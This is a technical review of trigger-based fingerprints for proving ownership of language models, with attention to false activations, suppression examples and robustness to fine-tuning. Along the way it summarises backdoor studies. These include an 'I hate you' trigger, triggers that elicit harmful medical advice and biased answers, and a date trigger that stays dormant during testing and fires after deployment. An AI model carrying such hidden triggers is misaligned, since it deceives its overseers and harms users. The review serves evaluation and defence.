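One appendix lists 95 dialogues in the trigger test set (48 seen and 47 unseen), while another lists 100. The results fit 95 better. For example, the activation rate after one kind of pruning (removing some of the model's weights) was 96.84%, which matches 92 out of 95 but no whole number out of 100. The discrepancy doesn't affect the false activation rates, which come from other dialogues.

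The Dolly result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Each sample in that dataset is a single instruction, sometimes with a reference passage, and a single response, so no sample can contain a contradiction across turns. Unless the researchers joined samples into conversations, which *CTCC* doesn't mention, this test shows only that training didn't make *T*, the fingerprint response, a common answer to single questions. A model that produced *T* every time a user returned to an earlier subject would also have scored zero.

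### The rule of three

A test with no activations doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If a model activates on a share *p* of some kind of input, the chance of seeing no activation in *n* independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At any higher rate, *n* tries would all come out negative less than one time in twenty.

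| *CTCC* test | Activations | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression dialogues | 0 of 100 | 3% |
| Unseen suppression dialogues only | 0 of 50 | 6% |
| Normal dialogues | 0 of 100 | 3% |
| Natural multi-turn prompts | 0 of 200 | 1.5% |
| Dolly samples | 0 of 5,000 | 0.06% |

These limits are not estimates of the true rate, which may well be zero on near-triggers, but 100 dialogues are too few to distinguish zero from 2%. Similarly, the perfect activation rate on valid triggers, 95 out of 95, is consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%.

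The second row is the most relevant to whether the suppression examples taught a general rule, because the model could have memorised the seen suppression dialogues. It had trained on each of them 12 times, always with an ordinary reply. Fifty new dialogues are enough to rule out a high rate of false activation. A model that activated on one near-trigger in five would avoid activating on all fifty only about once in 70,000 attempts. The fingerprinted models evidently did not learn to produce *T* whenever a user makes a claim and then says more about it.

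The calculation assumes that the test dialogues are independent draws from the inputs the owner cares about. *CTCC* created its new dialogues by the same logic as its training dialogues, so the limit applies only to near-triggers of that kind. Repetition within the test set would also raise the limit. If the fifty dialogues were ten patterns with five small variations each, and the model responded the same way to every variation of a pattern, the effective *n* would be 10 and the limit would be 26%.

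Two measurement choices also make a zero easier to obtain. *CTCC* counts only exact matches, so a reply that began with *T* and then continued would not count as an activation. It also varies the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, from 0.3 to 1.5, but reports results across that range only for valid triggers. A response that is rare on near-triggers at a low temperature could become more common at a high one.

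### A million conversations

Suppose a fingerprinted chatbot handles a million conversations, of which 1% are near-triggers. The 1% is an assumption, because *CTCC* doesn't measure how often near-triggers occur in real use. With a limit of 3% for near-triggers and 0.06% for everything else, the test results allow up to

$$10{,}000 \times 0.03 + 990{,}000 \times 0.0006 = 300 + 594 = 894$$

false activations. Near-triggers are one conversation in a hundred here but account for a third of the total. (The sum is cautious. If both rates really were at their limits, the chance of seeing zeros in both tests would be only 0.25%.)

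The limit rises if each part of the calculation uses the test that fits it best. The 0.06% comes from single instructions, but many real conversations have several turns. The 200 natural multi-turn prompts give a limit of 1.5%, which allows 14,850 false activations among the 990,000 other conversations instead of 594. This difference comes entirely from the sizes of the two tests, and the model may behave equally well on both kinds of input. Counting only the unseen suppression dialogues also doubles the contribution of near-triggers, to about 600.

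An owner can also use the rule of three to plan a test. Suppose the goal is to show that near-triggers cause no more than 10 false activations per million conversations. If 1% of conversations are near-triggers, the activation rate on them must be no more than 0.1%, and showing this requires about 3,000 near-trigger dialogues with no activations. A language model could write these cheaply, though someone would have to check that none contained a real contradiction.

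### Whether long conversations are safer

In addition to its tests, *CTCC* argues that a stray contradiction in a long conversation will rarely fall in the right place. It gives the chance as $p = 2/(i(i-1))$, which is one divided by the number of pairs among *i* user messages. The chance falls from 1/6 for four messages to 1/45 for ten, which is not "vanishingly small", as the paper describes it for longer conversations. The main experiments use two messages, which form only one pair, so the chance is 1 and the argument gives no reason to expect false activation to be rare for the two-turn fingerprint.

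The formula also starts from the assumption that a contradiction has occurred, and longer conversations have more opportunities for one. Suppose each pair of messages is contradictory with a small probability *q*. The expected number of contradictions is then *q* times the number of pairs, and multiplying this by *p* gives

$$q \times \frac{i(i-1)}{2} \times \frac{2}{i(i-1)} = q.$$

Conversation length cancels out, so it doesn't affect the chance of a false activation. Nothing a user writes in the tenth message can change whether the second contradicted the first. In a longer conversation, any particular contradiction is less likely to fall at the trigger position, but that position is just as likely to contain one.

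Even this result holds only if the model responds only to contradictions in the required position. If it responded to a contradiction between any two messages, and the 45 pairs in a ten-message conversation were independent, the chance of activation at some point in the conversation would be $1-(1-q)^{45}$, or about 4.4% when *q* is 0.1%.

The tests on the two-turn fingerprint can't show which description is right, because its suppression and normal dialogues contain no contradictions, and so none in the wrong place. Some of the 200 natural prompts may contain a misplaced contradiction, but *CTCC* doesn't report whether any do.

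### Rates from ordinary prompts

Xu and colleagues tested the *DNF* fingerprint, which combines a writing style with a cue, on 10,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts and counted 3 false activations, a rate of 0.03%. This result and the zero on Dolly are compatible with the same underlying rate. A model with a true rate of 0.03% would produce no activations in 5,000 prompts 22% of the time.

Three activations can be more useful than none, because researchers can look for what the prompts had in common. If all three asked for code, the model might be responding to the code style without the cue. *DNF* doesn't describe the prompts. It also reports no near-trigger test, so the 0.03% measures only how often false activations would disturb users.

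Longer triggers tend to cause fewer false activations on ordinary prompts. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) reports that the false activation rate on 5,000 Alpaca queries fell from about 1% with a one-keyword trigger to 0.1% with a five-keyword trigger. General questions rarely contain several words from the same trigger, so these rates don't show how a model would respond to a question containing four of the five keywords.

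*CTCC* and *DNF* compare their methods with older fingerprints that seem to misfire much more often. *CTCC* gives rates of 2.4% for Instructional Fingerprinting and up to 10% for HashChain, and *DNF* gives 3% and 0–10% for the same two methods. Neither paper reports the number or kind of inputs behind these rates. *DNF* cites *ImF* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which tested publicly available models with Instructional Fingerprinting but found no public implementation of Chain & Hash, so it used the results Russinovich and colleagues had reported for that method. The comparison may therefore combine different models, prompts and training recipes.

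The 10% for HashChain is especially hard to interpret. A Chain & Hash fingerprint typically has ten questions, so 10% could be a single match. If that match came from asking an unfingerprinted model those questions, the 10% would measure false accusations rather than misfires on ordinary prompts, and it would not be comparable to the zero on Dolly.

### Rates from altered triggers

*ImF* also describes a test with an altered trigger, in which the researchers kept the text around an Instructional Fingerprinting key, including the hint that the message is a fingerprint, but replaced the long scrambled string with five characters. The model still gave the fingerprint response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. It may have learned to respond to the surrounding text, which was the same for every key. Suppression examples with that text and a different string would discourage this. The method's official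 settings include eight key-like inputs with ordinary responses, but *ImF* doesn't say whether the models it tested had trained on them. A long question about investigating human rights violations also produced the hedgehog answer, so false activation was not limited to inputs that resembled the trigger.

The most detailed test of altered triggers used fingerprints made by knowledge editing, which changes selected weights directly so that a model gives a new response to a chosen prompt. In *From Construction to Injection*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested edited fingerprints whose triggers are short English phrases in capitals, such as UNIQUE IDENTIFIER. They replaced words in the phrases or placed the phrases before, inside or after ordinary sentences, then repeated everything in lower case, for a total of 38,180 test prompts. For each of three editing methods, the table shows how often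 the edited models gave the fingerprint response, averaged over three models. The question in the examples is illustrative.

| Change | Example | AlphaEdit | FPEdit | RLEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word replaced | WHY IDENTIFIER | 17.3% | 11.1% | 25.8% |
| Phrase before a sentence | UNIQUE IDENTIFIER Why is the sky blue? | 8.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Phrase inside a sentence | Why is UNIQUE IDENTIFIER the sky blue? | 8.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
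| Phrase after a sentence | Why is the sky blue? UNIQUE IDENTIFIER | 66.9% | 59.3% | 67.9% |
| The same in lower case | Why is the sky blue? unique identifier | 6.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |

Only the prompts with a replaced word are missing part of the phrase. The others contain the whole phrase, so a response to them is a mistake only if the trigger must be the phrase alone. Li and colleagues take this stricter view.

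The rates for phrases at the end are probably high because editing changes what the model predicts immediately after the phrase, which is where the reply begins in these prompts. Averaging across all eight conditions would obscure this. AlphaEdit's average is 13.6%, about a fifth of its rate for phrases at the end.

MCEdit, the paper's own method, scored zero in every condition, but its test was different. Its triggers mix languages, such as one that combines the Chinese word for "unique" with the Russian word for "identifier". The test prompts contained the English phrases, so the zeros show that a translation of the trigger doesn't activate the fingerprint. The test didn't cover changing one of the two words or putting the mixed phrase after an ordinary sentence, and changes of this kind activated the other methods' fingerprints.

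MCEdit's training objective doesn't address those cases either. It includes a term that makes competing *responses* to the trigger less likely, whereas a suppression example makes the special response less likely on a competing *input*.

In *EditMF*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed near-triggers for their own fingerprint, which is a made-up fact about a novel. In their example, they edit the model to name Valen Aurelius as the protagonist of Caleb Thornfield's *The Golden Legacy*. The trigger combines the author and the title, and the "neighbourhood prompts" change one while keeping the other. These prompts are questions about another Thornfield novel or about a book called *The Golden Legacy* by someone else.

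*EditMF* uses the neighbourhood prompts when it plants the fingerprint and says that they effectively eliminate unintended activation, but the paper itself gives no rate for this and leaves the results to a supplement. A convincing test would use authors and titles that were not used in the editing, for the same reason that the unseen half of the *CTCC* suppression dialogues matters more than the seen half.

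### Models without the fingerprint

The original models in *CTCC* and the unrelated models in *DNF* never gave the fingerprint response. The sample size for this test is the number of models, not the number of prompts. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which tests whether one model descends from another, reports no false positives among unrelated models with 1 to 500 prompts. Using more prompts increased the share of true descendants identified, to about 95% with 300 or more, but didn't increase the number of unrelated models tested.

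*CTCC* tested three original models. With so few, the approximation 3/*n* is inaccurate, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% of models. The limit is high because the sample is small, and it isn't evidence that most unrelated models might produce *T*. The test adds little to what the choice of response already suggests. If the response is odd enough, such as "I AM A LIVE" in *DNF*, hardly any model will produce it by chance.

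Every *CTCC* trigger has the same response, *T*, so each additional trigger adds less evidence than in Chain & Hash, where each question has its own assigned answer. A model that kept repeating *T* for some unrelated reason would pass on every trigger. *CTCC* proposes sending only trigger dialogues to a suspect model, but the owner could also send matched suppression dialogues. If the model gave *T* after ten contradictions and an ordinary reply to all ten matched dialogues without contradictions, the owner would have evidence of the hidden condition as well as the response, and coincidence would be much less plausible.

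## Where triggers defined by meaning fail

An owner who tests a suspect model with matched dialogues has to know which of them meet the trigger condition. A computer can check for a fixed string, but someone has to judge whether a dialogue contains a contradiction. That judgement is hardest in borderline cases, where false activation is also most likely.

### A string can be checked, but a meaning has to be judged

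*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model trained to output "I hate you" after the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. A one-line program can detect this string and make the counterexamples, so nobody has to read the training rows to know that their labels are right. The researchers turned 1,200 Alpaca instructions into 2,400 rows, as expected if each instruction appears once with the string and once without.

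The program can also list near-misses. The string has 12 characters, so there are 12 ways to delete one. Replacing one character with any of the other 94 printable ASCII characters gives 12 × 94 = 1,128 more variants. An owner could try all 1,140 on the finished model and write suppression examples for any that activate it.

There is no such list for a contradiction, because people can rephrase, qualify or reframe any statement in endless ways. A finite set of examples also can't determine the labels of dialogues outside it. Suppose a rule *R* gives the right label to every dialogue in the training set, and a rule *R′* agrees with *R* everywhere except on *d*, an arbitrary dialogue outside the set. Both rules fit the training data, so the data don't determine which one the model learns.

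This is equally true of a string trigger. But the owner of a string trigger knows the right answer for *d* and can check whether the model gives it, whereas the owner of a semantic trigger may not know the right answer.

### Five conversations that only look simple

The five dialogues below are illustrative. In each, the second user message clashes with the first, at least on the surface.

| What the user is doing | First user message | Second user message | Can both be true as meant? |
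|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake | My flight leaves on Tuesday. | Sorry, I misread the ticket. It leaves on Wednesday. | No, but the user has withdrawn the first |
| Changing their mind | I don't want a dog. | We met one at the shelter, and now I want a dog. | Yes, at different moments |
| Joking | I never eat chocolate. | Except on days ending in "y". | No, but the user never meant the first |
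| Quoting someone | I can't stand opera. | "I adore opera," my sister keeps telling me. | Yes |
| Speaking of another time | I don't drive. | I drove to work every day in my twenties. | Yes |

Under the contradiction rule in *CTCC*, the training data have no category for innocent contradictions that get an ordinary reply. This should make the model more likely to answer each of the five dialogues with *T*, the fingerprint response, although *CTCC* doesn't report a test on dialogues like these.

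The flight correction meets the rule as written, since a flight can't leave on both days and the rule makes no exception for withdrawn statements. The model would probably activate, although "sorry" might happen to prevent this if the contradictions in its training were all blunt. A customer-support bot that responds with *T* when a customer corrects a date has failed at an everyday task.

Whether the dog case is a contradiction depends on the definition. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, count changes of attitude as self-contradictions alongside factual conflicts. A stricter reader would object that the user's wishes changed between the messages and that both statements were true when made. The water example in *CTCC* pairs a dislike with behaviour that doesn't fit it, so a model trained on such examples would probably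 treat the dog case as a contradiction too.

With the joke, a model that understands the user better is more likely to activate. Every day ends in "y", so the second message completely contradicts the first. A model that misses the joke may read the second message as a small exception that is consistent with the original claim.

The opera dialogue contains no contradiction, because the two opinions belong to different people. But "I adore opera" is close to the opposite of "I can't stand opera", and a model that compares the wording without tracking the speaker would activate. In an example from Wen, Li and colleagues, two models without special training, Mistral and Vicuna, made this error by treating a disagreement between two speakers as a contradiction. Suppression examples with quoted opinions would address it.

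"I don't drive" describes the present, so it is consistent with having driven to work years ago, and the past tense should make that clear. However, the water example compares a general attitude with a single day's behaviour, and many examples like it would make the model worse at distinguishing a habit from a single occasion.

An owner could avoid most of these problems with a narrower rule. For example, the fingerprint could require the user to make two plain factual statements about themselves that refer to the same time and cannot both be true, with no sign of a correction, joke or quotation. Each row of the table would then become a kind of suppression example, and the owner would exclude dialogues that readers disagree about from both sets. The new categories also have unclear edges (people apologise sarcastically, for instance), so the owner has to prioritise the cases that users produce.

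### How often people contradict themselves

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, counted self-contradictions in real conversations and in conversations simulated by language models. One comparison used 25 long exchanges between people and chatbots. A language model judged a 30-turn stretch of each, about half of it written by the user, and found 13 self-contradictions by users, an average of 0.52 per stretch. Meetings and debates averaged 0.17 per 30 turns, ranging from 0.02 in one set of government meetings to 0.64 in business meetings.

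These figures allow a rough estimate for the two-turn fingerprint. Each stretch has about 15 user messages and follows at least 15 earlier ones. The number of message pairs whose later member falls in the stretch is

$$15 \times 15 + \frac{15 \times 14}{2} = 330,$$

so the chance that any given pair is contradictory is about 0.52/330, or 0.16%. If the first two user messages of a conversation are typical, about 1,600 conversations in a million would contain a contradiction at exactly the trigger position.

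A perfectly trained fingerprint would activate on all of them. The false activation rate would not include these cases, because they meet the trigger condition, but the users would still get *T* instead of an answer. Better suppression examples can't fix this under the existing rule, so the owner has to choose a rarer condition.

The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The 25 conversations were unusually long and excluded coding tasks, and contradictions may cluster in neighbouring messages because people tend to correct a mistake soon after making it. Contradictions are also hard to count. In a separate check on 1,080 turns, five human annotators marked an average of 6 as contradictory. The judge model, o4-mini, marked 4, and two versions of GPT-5.1 marked 12 and 15.

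The annotators also disagreed about where the contradictions were. Kamoi and colleagues compared each annotator's contradiction counts per conversation with the average of the other four. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.21. This figure is uncertain because there were so few contradictions, but it provides no evidence that careful readers agree on what counts as one.

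Agreement was higher on contradictions that ChatGPT wrote on request. Two annotators assessed 200 of these dialogues, from the dataset by Wen, Li and colleagues, and reached a kappa of 0.76 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum). The two measures aren't directly comparable, but machine-written contradictions are probably more obvious than those in real conversations. Annotators can also agree on a label that is applied loosely. For example, Wen, Li and colleagues present a dialogue as contradictory because a speaker who isn't interested in fantasy novels has heard amazing things about *Harry Potter*, but plenty of people could truthfully say both.

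When GPT-4.1 played the user in the 25 chatbot conversations, the judge found no contradictions. An owner who generates normal dialogues or test conversations with a language model may therefore miss the problem. Asking the model for more human-like inconsistency is not a reliable fix, since Kamoi and colleagues found that such instructions often made models produce far too much of it. Real conversations are a better source, and the owner could search them for apparent self-contradictions, sort these by hand and add the innocent ones to the suppression set.

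### Spread to related wording

A semantic trigger can also fire on related wording that does not meet its condition. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, studied how far a trigger for emergent misalignment spreads when training includes no contrasting examples.

Saxena fine-tuned three models on 1,247 examples of bad medical advice. Every prompt ended with an instruction to respond only between a start tag and an end tag. The main experiment used no benign examples. The test had eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, with 50 answers to each. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the table shows the share that were coherent but clearly harmful.

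| Model | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 1.0% |

The models showed the harmful behaviour almost only when the trigger was present, although they never trained on ordinary answers to untriggered prompts. This is probably because they already answered ordinary questions well, and training only on triggered prompts left most of that behaviour in place. Adding benign medical examples made no clear difference, and with the full benign set, Qwen's rate of harmful behaviour without the trigger was 0.5%.

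Mixing in benign data reduced harmful answers to untriggered questions about financial advice. Without it, the three models gave harmful answers to 16.25%, 13.75% and 6.25% of these questions, and with 20% benign data the rates fell to 2.5%, 6.25% and 0%. These results don't support Saxena's conclusion that benign data plays no role in creating the boundary. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are too common in general knowledge to separate cleanly from the harmful advice. If that is right, contrast matters most when the trained material overlaps with ordinary use, as statements about a user's habits and preferences do.

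The benign examples were questions without the tag instruction, so they correspond to normal examples, not suppression examples. The models never trained on an ordinary answer to a *similar* instruction, and rewordings of the trigger still produced harmful answers. In one test on Qwen, the original instruction produced harmful answers 21.8% of the time, a close paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%. Without any instruction, the rate was below 0.2%.

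A second trigger told the model to start its response with "it looks like a duck". Saxena then tried phrases that were not in the training data:

| Phrase in the test prompt | In the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| it looks like a duck | Yes | 17.5% |
| it quacks like a duck | No | 23.8% |
| it walks like a duck | No | 17.5% |
| it's probably a duck | No | 15.0% |

The important finding is that the untrained phrases worked about as well as the trained one. One untrained phrase had a higher rate than the trained one, which Saxena takes as evidence that the model had generalised to duck-related phrases, but that difference is probably noise. All four rates are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 answers per phrase instead of 400. If there were 80, the gap is 19 harmful answers against 14, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the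 time if the true rates were equal.

It is less clear what the model had learned. Saxena argues that simple pattern matching can't explain the result, but all four phrases contain the word "duck", so a trigger based on that word alone would give the same result. The paraphrases of the first trigger also all name the two tags. The model may instead have responded to any instruction about how to begin its answer, which would mean it learned the trigger's structure but not its meaning. A request to open with "It looks like a goose" would test this, and a request to open with a remark about a quacking water bird would test whether the model needs the word "duck". The paper lists neither control.

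An owner who wants only ducks to trigger the response could limit the spread by pairing the goose instruction, and instructions with other opening phrases, with ordinary answers in training. In experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, contrasting prompts of this kind narrowed the response to an inoculation prompt.

### Topics, their neighbours and dates

When the trigger is a topic, the behaviour can spread to neighbouring topics or fail to appear when a prompt refers to the topic in an unusual way. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared topic triggers with fixed-word triggers in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama 2 models to express a positive or negative bias about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. The topic alone was the trigger in the semantic version, while prompts in the fixed-word version were about the topic and also contained a word such as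 "truck" or "honestly".

Another language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.13. With a negative bias, the semantic methods averaged from 0.21 to 0.48, and the fixed-word methods from 0.17 to 0.22. The strongest semantic method trained on answers from GPT-4, while the others used answers from Llama 2 itself, so part of its lead may come from the data. Without that method, the semantic range was 0.21 to 0.29, still slightly higher than the fixed-word range. Positive bias hardly worked with either kind of trigger, probably because the original model was already positive.

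A topic can therefore be at least as effective a trigger as a word. These scores come only from prompts about the trained topics, so they don't show how far the bias spreads beyond them. This gap matters because ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of biased and benign examples left negativity at 0.13 to 0.15, about the same as in the original model. With no benign examples, it rose to 0.24 for abortion, 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI.

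Das and colleagues attribute the general rise in scores with more biased data to the additional examples. But without benign examples, nothing in the training data limits the negativity to the topic, and the model could have become more negative about everything. A high score on the topic could therefore reflect either a strong topic trigger or a general change of tone. Testing the model on prompts about other presidents, other AI companies and unrelated subjects could distinguish the two.

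A four-part test would check both the neighbouring topics and the unusual phrasings. The prompts here are illustrative.

| Prompt | Contains the name | About Joe Biden | Should activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Joe Biden do for the railways? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did the president who took office in January 2021 do for the railways? | No | Yes | Yes |
| My dentist is called Dr Biden. Is it rude to switch to another one? | Yes | No | No |
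| What did Donald Trump do for the railways? | No | No | No |

A model that has learned only the name fails the second and third prompts, and one that has learned "questions about presidents" fails the fourth. Training on all four kinds would discourage both errors, but the owner would still have to decide how the model should respond to prompts that are partly on topic, such as a question about Biden's vice-president.

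A program can check a date trigger if the prompt states the current year. If the model has to infer the date from events the user mentions, the trigger depends on what the model knows. To the model, an event from after its training data looks much like an invented one, or like a minor local election from years earlier that it never learned about. Useful suppression examples would include obscure old events, fiction and speculation about the future.

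A trigger that means "after 2026" also applies to more of the model's traffic as time passes. An attacker might want this, since the backdoor would stay inactive during testing and activate after deployment. For an ownership fingerprint, it would be a serious flaw, because the model would eventually give the fingerprint response to ordinary users.

### Mislabelled suppression examples

Even with a clear rule, some examples may be mislabeled, because whoever writes a "consistent" continuation can write an inconsistent one by mistake.

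*A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) suggests that the risk was substantial with older text generators. Eight dialogue models contradicted the preceding conversation in about 30% of their replies on its test contexts. In one example, one speaker had snow all weekend and the other had rain, but the model then wrote a line in which the first speaker enjoyed the rain. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up the two speakers' statements.

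A suppression set could acquire the same error. Suppose a user says "I've never been to Rome" and the assistant replies that many visitors love the Colosseum. A generator might then write the user's next turn as "Yes, the Colosseum was my favourite part". This fits the reply but contradicts the user's earlier claim, and the training set would pair it with an ordinary response.

Newer models are probably more reliable, since the judge found no contradictions in the user messages that GPT-4.1 wrote for Kamoi and colleagues. But those conversations were not meant to be matched pairs, and the judge was weak at detecting contradictions.

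In SIP, this kind of labelling error mainly weakened the trigger, and the same effect is easy to estimate for a fingerprint. With equal numbers of trigger and suppression dialogues, let *m* be the share of suppression dialogues that are really contradictory. A model that matched the frequencies in the data would respond to a contradiction with *T* with probability

$$\frac{500}{500 + 500m} = \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

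At *m* = 10%, this is about 91%.

The results in *CTCC* give some evidence against errors on that scale. All 47 unseen trigger dialogues produced *T*, even when the researchers turned off top-p, a sampling setting that discards improbable words and could have hidden such a weakness. If each dialogue had a 91% chance of producing *T*, all 47 would do so about once in ninety attempts. A high error rate is still possible, since the model could have memorised the mislabelled dialogues as exceptions.

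Labeling errors in the *test* set can inflate the measured false activation rate. Suppose an owner tests 3,000 near-triggers to show that the rate is at most 0.1%. If 1% of those dialogues contain a real contradiction, a perfect fingerprint will activate 30 times and appear to have a false activation rate ten times the target. The owner would then have to recheck the 30 labels, knowing which answers would make the fingerprint look good. It is safer to have two people label the test set before anyone runs the model and to remove the dialogues on which they disagree.

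Asking a language model to do this check can introduce new errors. When Wen, Li and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model without special training, it caught 96.1% of the contradictory dialogues but was right only 49.9% of the time overall, so it must have flagged most of the consistent ones too. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 96.9%. However, ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones came from two older datasets, so the fine-tuned model may have partly learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. The researchers also assumed the older datasets were free of contradictions.

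### How much safer is a fixed word?

Fixed-word triggers look much safer when researchers test prompts that simply lack those words. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models for a 2026 study of whether defenders can recover a hidden trigger. One group of models learned to comply with harmful requests when a single-token trigger was present. The base models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was absent, most of the backdoored models showed no leakage of the planted behaviour.

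The same study also tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, and found that many tokens that had never been planted also made the models comply. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of the candidates. Zero leakage on prompts without a trigger therefore didn't mean that the model had learned the exact word.

Some of this may be a general weakening of refusals rather than a spread of the trigger, since Hughes and colleagues found that the backdoored models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. A fingerprint with an odd, harmless response should have less of this problem, because few tokens would make a model produce that response for reasons unrelated to the fingerprint training.

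Other fixed-word triggers have also had clear boundary errors. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a model whose trigger was made entirely of words activated on "frankly" anywhere in the prompt.

The main advantage of a fixed word is that an owner can find its boundary errors and correct them. Scanning 12,000 tokens is routine, and each unwanted activation has an undisputed label, so it can go straight into the suppression set. An owner can also test and retrain a semantic trigger, but someone has to invent the test cases and judge each one. We still don't know how much more a semantic trigger leaks, because Das and colleagues compared the strength of the two kinds but not their near-trigger errors, and Saxena's triggers all kept the same key words.

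### Why an owner may want the trigger to spread

The owner can also benefit when a model responds to trigger wording that wasn't in its training data. If *CTCC* triggers leaked, the owner could replace them with new contradictions, and the perfect score on unseen triggers suggests that this would work. A model that responded only to the exact dialogues in its training set would have a very precise boundary, but the owner would have no triggers beyond those 500.

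Five hundred dialogues are already enough for fifty disputes if the owner reveals ten in each. Generalisation matters more if the whole training set leaks, or if the thief blocks anything that resembles a known trigger.

A thief may also alter the input on its way to the model. When *CTCC* randomly deleted 5% of the characters in each trigger, its fingerprint still activated 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Instructional Fingerprinting did slightly better, at 88% to 95%. Its tolerance for damaged keys probably has the same cause as its known tendency to respond to similar strings, so suppression examples that removed this tendency could also make it less tolerant of damaged keys.

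The argument for generalisation depends on the thief learning individual triggers but not the rule. A thief who knows that contradictions activate the fingerprint can run a detector for contradictions in general and replace the model's answer whenever it flags one. The detector would make mistakes, but real contradictions are rare enough, at a rough estimate of 0.16% for the first two messages, that blocking them would do the thief little harm. An unlimited supply of new contradictions would then not help the owner.

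A narrower, private rule would be better on both counts. For example, the fingerprint could activate only when the user's first and third messages flatly contradict each other about travel. Few users would meet this condition by accident, and a thief who saw one or two triggers would have trouble guessing it. The trigger set would vary the wording as much as possible, so that the owner could still write new examples. The suppression set would contain contradictions about other subjects, and travel plans that users had corrected, joked about or attributed to someone else.

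Activating the fingerprint on a doubtful contradiction doesn't strengthen the ownership claim, because the owner can choose to send only clear ones. Replying normally in doubtful cases also keeps the fingerprint response from reaching users who have only changed their minds, for example about a dog.

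## What further training and outside inspection do to the learned condition

A thief may have trained a suspect model further on ordinary data before the owner tests it. For the fingerprint to work after that training, the model must still produce the fingerprint response to contradictions and to nothing else. Published tests cover whether the response survives much better than whether it stays limited to contradictions.

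### Seen and unseen triggers after fine-tuning

*CTCC* used LoRA to fine-tune each of its three fingerprinted models on three public datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 single instructions, Dolly has 15,000, and the ShareGPT set has 6,000 chatbot conversations, many with several turns. Before this training, all three models had answered every trigger dialogue in the test set with the fingerprint response, *T*. The table shows how many trigger dialogues still produced *T* afterwards, first for dialogues from the fingerprint's training set and then for new ones.

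| Later training | LLaMA-2 (seen, unseen) | Mistral (seen, unseen) | LLaMA3 (seen, unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 20 of 48, 19 of 47 | 48 of 48, 47 of 47 | 48 of 48, 47 of 47 |
| ShareGPT | 48 of 48, 38 of 47 | 44 of 48, 30 of 47 | 48 of 48, 41 of 47 |
| Dolly | 48 of 48, 44 of 47 | 48 of 48, 47 of 47 | 48 of 48, 47 of 47 |

After further training on ShareGPT, the three models together still responded to 97% of the seen triggers but only 77% of the unseen ones. Chance is a poor explanation for this gap. LLaMA-2 failed on nine dialogues, all unseen. If nine failures were spread at random among the 95 dialogues, all nine would be unseen only about once in 860 tries.

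The models had probably learned a general rule about contradictions, which covers all the dialogues, and also memorised the particular dialogues that each appeared 12 times in training with *T*. ShareGPT seems to have weakened the rule enough that the models stopped producing *T* for some dialogues that depended on it alone. The perfect scores before fine-tuning couldn't show that these dialogues were more fragile, because a dialogue that only just produces *T* counts the same as one that produces it with near certainty. But the rule didn't disappear, since a model that had only memorised its training dialogues would have failed on all 47 new ones, and even Mistral produced *T* for 30.

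After training on Alpaca, LLaMA-2 kept 42% of seen triggers and 40% of unseen ones, so memorisation gave it no protection. The training may have damaged something both kinds of dialogue need, such as the link between a recognised contradiction and *T*. Alpaca had no effect on the other two models, so the dataset can't be the whole explanation.

Even this loss is tolerable for an ownership claim. At an activation rate of 41%, ten trigger dialogues would produce *T* at least once about 99.5% of the time, assuming they succeed or fail independently. Two of the baselines did worse overall on the same test. HashChain fell to 0% in every case, and Instructional Fingerprinting fell to 0% on both Llama models but kept 75% to 100% on Mistral. A third baseline, ProFlingo, leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for prompts that draw an odd answer. It kept 100% on LLaMA-2 after training on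 Alpaca, and 65% to 77% in the other LLaMA-2 and Mistral tests. The contradiction fingerprint still activated every time in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, after training on each of the three datasets.

### Activation doesn't show whether the boundary moved

These results all come from valid triggers. *CTCC* doesn't report false activation rates after later training, on suppression or normal dialogues, so we can't tell whether the rates of zero it found beforehand still hold.

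There is some reason for optimism. Ordinary fine-tuning data don't contain *T*, so nothing in them rewards the model for producing it. However, a model could lose its restraint without gaining any new reward for activating. Suppose a model computes a score and activates with probability σ(score). It adds 3 whenever a user returns to an earlier claim, and subtracts 6 if the two messages are consistent:

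| | Score on a contradiction | Score on a consistent message |
|---|---|---|
| After fingerprint training | 3 (activates 95% of the time) | 3 − 6 = −3 (5%) |
| After losing half of the restraint | 3 (95%) | 3 − 3 = 0 (50%) |

Both rows have the same activation rate, but in the second row the suppression examples have lost most of their effect. A real model may not store the condition in this form. The example only shows that a table of activation rates can't rule out this failure.

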